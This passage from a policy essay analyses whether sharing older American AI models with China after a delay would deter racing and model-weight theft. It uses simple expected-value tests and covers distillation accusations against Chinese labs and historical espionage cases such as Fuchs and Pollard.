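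The paper also argues that a close race is bad for safety. If Chinese models are just behind American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Stafford and Trager's model gives this some support, because in it a laggard that gets too close prefers racing to a deal. If shared models speed up the laggard's own research, it could therefore abandon the deal that gave it those models.

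The drawback of sharing described in this argument is real, despite Anthropic's commercial interest. How serious it is depends on how much a shared model can help a country with few chips. Anthropic says that better methods multiply the value of computing power but cannot replace it. By the same reasoning, a recipient short of chips would get less research out of a shared model, since every copy it ran would take up chips it could have used for training. But if Chinese laboratories have stayed close largely by learning from American models, as Anthropic also claims, access to those models must be worth a lot even to a country with few chips.

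### What an old model adds to a short lag

The best reply to Anthropic is that China is already too close behind the United States for old American models to help it much. A Chinese laboratory that wanted a model to write code for its experiments would choose the best Chinese model over a year-old American one. It would also learn more from distilling newer American models through an interface, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already do, than from the old one. If so, the recipient's chance of winning in the example would stay close to 20 per cent.

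A model's weights let researchers study how it works inside. They also let researchers read the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and training another model on these probabilities can work better than training it on written answers alone. A delivery might also include one of the leader's unreleased models, with an ability that Chinese developers had not yet matched. But these advantages seem small compared with the models, researchers and methods that China already has.

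The reply answers the objection that sharing models after a twelve-month delay would help China catch up, but only because models that old would be worth so little. A model too old to help with research would not make second place more attractive either. If the leader shortened the delay enough to make the models valuable, China could use them in its research as well as in its hospitals and factories.

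Anthropic's objection becomes much stronger if its preferred policies succeed. If tighter controls left China well over a year behind, sharing a twelve-month-old American model would make second place more valuable, but it could also speed up Chinese research considerably, giving up part of the lead the controls had created.

A leader in that position could try to share the benefits of its models without helping the recipient's AI research. It could offer narrow systems for medicine or industry, or access through an interface that refused to assist with AI development. Suppose the recipient valued such access at 25 instead of 40, but its chance of winning stayed at 20 per cent. Under unconditional sharing, it would gain 5 by racing, compared with 8 if it had received the weights and its chance had risen to 30 per cent. The less generous offer would therefore give the recipient less reason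 to race. The restriction on AI development would be difficult to enforce, because code for training an AI model looks much like other software.

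## What stealing the current model is still worth

If a leader shares last year's model but keeps this year's, the recipient can still try to steal the newer one. The residual value of theft is what the current model is worth to a recipient that already has the older one. Part of that value is a head start of a few months, which shrinks quickly if the leader shares its models sooner. The rest comes from abilities that only the newest models have and from what the recipient could learn about the leader from a stolen model. Sharing sooner reduces these much less reliably.

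### A head start that fades

If the leader keeps its promise, a recipient that steals today's model only gets it early, because the leader would have delivered it at the end of the delay anyway. The advantage shrinks over that period, because the deliveries keep improving while the stolen model stays the same. Suppose AI improves steadily and the delay is twelve months. On the day of the theft, the recipient's best model is twelve months more advanced than it would otherwise have been. After six months the advantage is down to six months, and after a year it is gone.

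Adding up this advantage over time gives L²/2, where L is the delay in months. The total is 72 for a twelve-month delay, 18 for six months and 4.5 for three. Halving the delay therefore cuts the value of a single theft to a quarter.

China's own research limits the head start in the same way. China trails by about three months in general ability, so a stolen copy of the best public model would be better than its own models for only about three months, whatever delay the United States offered. A stolen model that the leader had already kept private for three months would put China six months ahead of its own work and would be worth four times as much on this measure.

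Unreleased models are therefore the more tempting target. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the theft of these models is the real risk to American interests, although public attention goes to products such as ChatGPT. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a released model's weights are worth much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and imagines one that makes it five times faster. At that rate, a year of research would take about ten weeks, and the thief's head start could grow instead of fading.

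Without that kind of help, a stolen model contributes little to building the next one, because weights reveal little about how a developer trained them, as Banerjee also notes.

### Abilities found only in the newest models

Progress is not always steady, and a new model can sometimes do something important that its predecessor could not. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing models they had not released. They had told the American government first, and they are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

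Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed a new discovery about algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Whitehouse said it would remain "the domain of national security", so states are best placed to use it.

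Anthropic had published weaker results in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. A rival that received the July model in December would have had a model that had produced impressive results in cryptography but, as far as outsiders know, not the ones that worried governments.

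That inference may not hold, because an older model might find the same flaws with more time or better guidance. Outsiders cannot test this while the companies withhold their methods. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves suggest that others could make similar discoveries, so the recipient might find the flaws through its own research, without stealing anything.

Still, the case shows why theft could remain worthwhile after the delay ends. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If the leader trained that ability out of a model before delivering it, the recipient would never get the ability, however short the delay. The written findings might also be worth more to a spy than the model that produced them, since a government could use them without running the model. The findings will lose value as organisations change their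 systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move to the new standards in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

### Learning what the leader can do

Even a recipient with no intention of attacking anyone would want to know which of its own systems the leader could break into. The United States told Britain about the cryptographic discovery through classified channels. It presumably did not tell China, which therefore knows that its main rival has found a flaw in algorithms now in use, but not which algorithms. China can partly protect itself by adopting post-quantum standards everywhere. Other kinds of attack may have no such general remedy, and the surest way for China to learn what the leader's current model could do to its networks would be to run the model against them.

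Older models would only partly meet this need, and a state would still have it after deciding to stop racing. The need might even grow, because a state that had closed its frontier laboratories would have fewer people who could judge from their own work what the leader had probably achieved.

The agreement creates another reason to spy. A recipient that has given up its own research in exchange for deliveries needs to know whether the leader is keeping its side of the bargain, and in particular whether it has a much better, undeclared model. American practice gives the recipient grounds for suspicion. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect a Chinese developer of copying their models' abilities. This is a reasonable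 defence against a rule-breaker, but a government that recommends quietly degrading what a rival receives will find it harder to persuade that rival that the deliveries are genuine.

A recipient could check for hidden progress using a few internal test results or a list of training runs, without the weights. Inspectors could supply the same information legally. This is the only motive for spying that the leader could largely remove by being more open, although it would have to reveal models it preferred to keep secret.

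### Chips and ageing

A shortage of chips limits how much a state can use a model, whether the model is stolen or shared. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put America's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. If both countries devoted the same share of their computing power to the same model, China could run about one copy for every five American ones. The shortage matters most for uses that need many copies, such as speeding up AI research or serving the public. Banerjee thinks a state that stole a model could not make money by selling access to it, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.

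An intelligence agency could use a stolen model with far fewer chips than a company serving millions of customers, because searching a particular network for weaknesses or testing its own defences takes much less computing power. A shortage of chips therefore reduces the commercial and research value of theft more than its value for espionage and defence.

A stolen model also becomes outdated, so a thief that wants to keep up has to steal every new generation, while a state that receives deliveries only has to wait. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of detecting each attempt, a thief has a 13 per cent chance of making four attempts unnoticed. Banerjee suggests the thief may have just one chance, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards, but then doubts this because good security is hard to achieve.

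### When theft pays

These considerations fit into a simple test. A recipient gains by stealing if

chance of success × gain from the model > chance of detection × chance of being cut off × value of future deliveries.

Suppose the current model would be worth 60 to the recipient if the leader shared nothing, and an attempt to steal it has a 30 per cent chance of success. Without sharing, the expected gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18, and the recipient has no deliveries to lose. With sharing, the current model is worth only 30 more than the shared one, so the expected gain falls to 9. Suppose also that future deliveries are worth 50 and the leader has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If the leader is certain to end deliveries after detecting it, the recipient expects to lose 20 and does better not to steal. If the leader has only a 30 per cent chance of carrying out that threat, the expected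 loss is 6, and the recipient steals.

On these numbers, deterring theft requires at least a 45 per cent chance that the leader would stop the deliveries. Under unconditional sharing, the recipient would keep its deliveries even if it stole, so it still gains from theft, though only half as much as before. Unconditional sharing could prevent a theft only if stealing had other drawbacks. For example, if the effort and diplomatic damage amounted to a loss of 10, the recipient would steal if the leader shared nothing, since it would expect to gain 18 from the theft, but not if the leader shared unconditionally, since it would expect to gain only 9.

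A longer delay affects both sides of the test, making the current model more worth stealing and future deliveries less worth keeping. The table assumes that the recipient would trail by 17 months without sharing and that the value of theft rises with the square of the delay, as above. Each month the offer cuts from that 17-month lag adds 10 to the value of future deliveries.

| Offered lag | Expected gain from theft | Expected loss if the leader is certain to stop | Chance of stopping needed to deter theft |
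|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 18 | 0 | No chance is enough |
| 15 months | 14 | 8 | No chance is enough |
| 12 months | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| 9 months | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| 6 months | 2 | 44 | 5% |

A fairly short delay is thus enough to deter a recipient that cares mostly about general progress. But suppose the newest model also has an ability worth 40 that the leader will never share. Under a twelve-month delay, the expected gain from theft rises to 21, slightly more than the recipient would lose even if the leader were certain to stop sharing. Under a six-month delay, the gain rises to about 14, and the leader must be 32 per cent likely to stop sharing, rather than 5 per cent, to deter theft. The table does not cover China's present position, because China would hardly notice the loss of year-old models.

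### Whether the leader would really stop

The leader has reasons not to carry out its threat to stop sharing. If it did, the recipient would have no further reason to hold back from racing, and the race would start at a worse moment for the leader because the theft has just brought the recipient closer to the frontier. The leader may also be unsure who was responsible for the theft, or unwilling to explain in public how it knows. A recipient that understands this will take the threat less seriously.

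A smaller penalty might work better because the leader would be more willing to impose it. In the example, if the leader withheld deliveries worth 25 every time it detected a theft, the recipient would lose 10 on average, more than its expected gain of 9. With a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, it would lose only 6 on average. An agreement could set smaller penalties in advance, perhaps a skipped delivery or a longer delay for two years, and reserve the complete cut-off for repeated or very damaging thefts.

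The American response to distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, gives some indication of how firm a leading state would be. Distillation is a lesser offence than stealing the model itself.

### The accusations about distillation

Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

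In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered activity up to August. It counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

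The three security agencies made broader claims in their September advisory. They named six Chinese companies, said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Chinese officials reject all of this. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* says the accusations over Kimi K3 have no real evidence or legal basis and ignore how soon Chinese models followed American ones. It adds that many American companies distil Chinese models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that after the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own technological strength and urged the United States not to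 make unfounded accusations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the news agency's questions.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who made the timing argument by joking that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. He leaves out Fable 5's first release on June 9, which lasted three days before the American export order. A developer can also add another model's answers late in training, without starting again. The timing makes it unlikely that K3 was mostly a copy of Fable 5, but Fable 5 could still have helped.

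The American case has flaws too. The agencies list the American models they say DeepSeek drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. The accusing companies compete with the ones they accuse, and much of the evidence is in their private records. Even so, several American companies have separately described similar activity, and the Chinese reply is partly that everybody does it. Chinese developers have probably used American models' answers on a large scale. It is much less certain that this is the core of their work, and Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign helped.

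Not every Chinese company seems to have made the same choice. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers in 2023 from distilling rival models and accepted that this would slow their progress.

### Why distillation is not weight theft

White House officials have described Moonshot's alleged distillation as stealing, but it differs from taking the weights in ways that matter for lagged sharing. A distiller receives only answers to its questions and must still train its own model on them, which takes chips and skill. A thief with the weights has the whole model and can run it immediately. A distiller also has to be able to question the model, so distillation doesn't work on unreleased models, which hold most of the residual value. In a joint letter described by CEPA, a policy research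 organisation, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation.

Large-scale distillation is evidence of what companies do when a model is useful and the penalty is small, not evidence that China steals weights. Just Security describes the expected cost to the distillers as "near-zero", because they quickly replace the accounts they lose and have faced no serious legal or commercial consequences.

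Washington's response in 2026 suggests that it would hesitate to cut off a rival. Officials threatened sanctions in July, and the agencies published their advisory on September 8, but that month's summit still went ahead. Alibaba, which the advisory accuses, still appears to hold its American licence for H200 chips. Punishment had also become riskier for Washington, because Beijing had promised to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A recipient looking at this record might well put the chance of a cut-off nearer to 30 per cent than to certainty. The comparison is imperfect, since no agreement made chip sales depend on an end to distillation, and stealing an unreleased model would be a much graver act.

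Lagged sharing would also do little to stop distillation, since the newest public models would still be better to distill from than the older models being shared. Identity checks and access restrictions would do more to prevent it.

Chips are a rough parallel. In February 2026, a month after Washington opened the way to H200 sales, a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips from the newer Blackwell generation. In July the White House's science director accused Moonshot of accessing banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. If the accusations are true, Chinese developers still wanted the newest chips enough to break the rules to get them. But smuggling had begun long before the licences, and Beijing kept most H200s out, so these cases cannot show whether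 a plentiful supply of older chips would have reduced smuggling.

### Spying on a partner

The Soviet Union stole American bomb secrets while it was receiving American technology. The two countries were allies against Germany, and the United States sent the Soviet Union trucks, aircraft and industrial equipment under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme, but kept the atomic bomb secret. Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs, who was part of a British team, and Theodore Hall, an American, separately gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved it a year or two.

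American officials knew by 1943 that Soviet agents were trying to penetrate the Manhattan Project. President Franklin Roosevelt kept sending Lend-Lease aid to the Soviet Union because the United States needed the Soviet army to keep fighting. The aid was worth a great deal to Moscow, but there was almost no chance that espionage would end it, so it gave Moscow little reason not to spy.

Even with the stolen bomb design, Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium, which took most of the four years between the end of the war and their first test. A country that stole an AI model but lacked chips would face a similar but milder obstacle, because the model's weights, unlike a bomb design, are a finished product.

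The case is a limited guide to lagged sharing. The United States never offered the Soviet Union any version of the bomb, so the theft does not show how a state behaves when it already receives an older version of what it wants. The aid was also a wartime measure that both sides expected to end.

In a later case, in the 1980s, Israel was already receiving some American intelligence but still paid Jonathan Pollard, an American navy analyst, for secret documents that the United States had not shared. Pollard was arrested in 1985 and later sentenced to life in prison, but American military aid to Israel continued. Israel was a close friend of the United States, so the United States was less likely to cut it off than it would be to cut off China.

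### Why racing and stealing may respond differently

A shorter delay does more than a strict condition to discourage stealing, but less to discourage racing. With a delay of one month, a recipient that stole the current model would usually gain little beyond what it was about to receive anyway. But a recipient that badly wanted to be first would still have to race. Unconditional sharing after a very short delay might therefore end most theft without ending the race.

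A long delay with a strict condition would tend to discourage racing more than theft. The leader has a fair chance of noticing a large training programme and stopping the deliveries, which gives the recipient a reason not to race. Theft is harder to notice, and the long delay means that the leader's current model is much better than the one the recipient has been given.

If the recipient does stop racing, theft becomes more attractive, so the leader could end the race and face more spying as a result. At present, China would gain about three months by stealing the best public American model. If it closed its frontier programme in return for models twelve months old, it would gain twelve months, and each theft would be worth sixteen times as much to it on the L²/2 measure. However, a recipient that had promised not to race could not openly use a stolen model to build a better one, so the theft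 would be less useful for research. The model would still be useful for defence and intelligence.

Conditional sharing with a delay of many months therefore seems more likely to reduce racing than theft, provided the deliveries are good enough for the recipient to want them. To reduce both, the leader would need a short delay, penalties it was willing to impose and good security. In the example, halving the chance of a successful theft to 15 per cent lowers the expected gain from stealing from 9 to 4.5, which is less than the 6 the recipient expects to lose even if it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the leader would stop deliveries. Tighter security may make racing more attractive, but without it the leader would be relying on a threat that the recipient has good reason to doubt.
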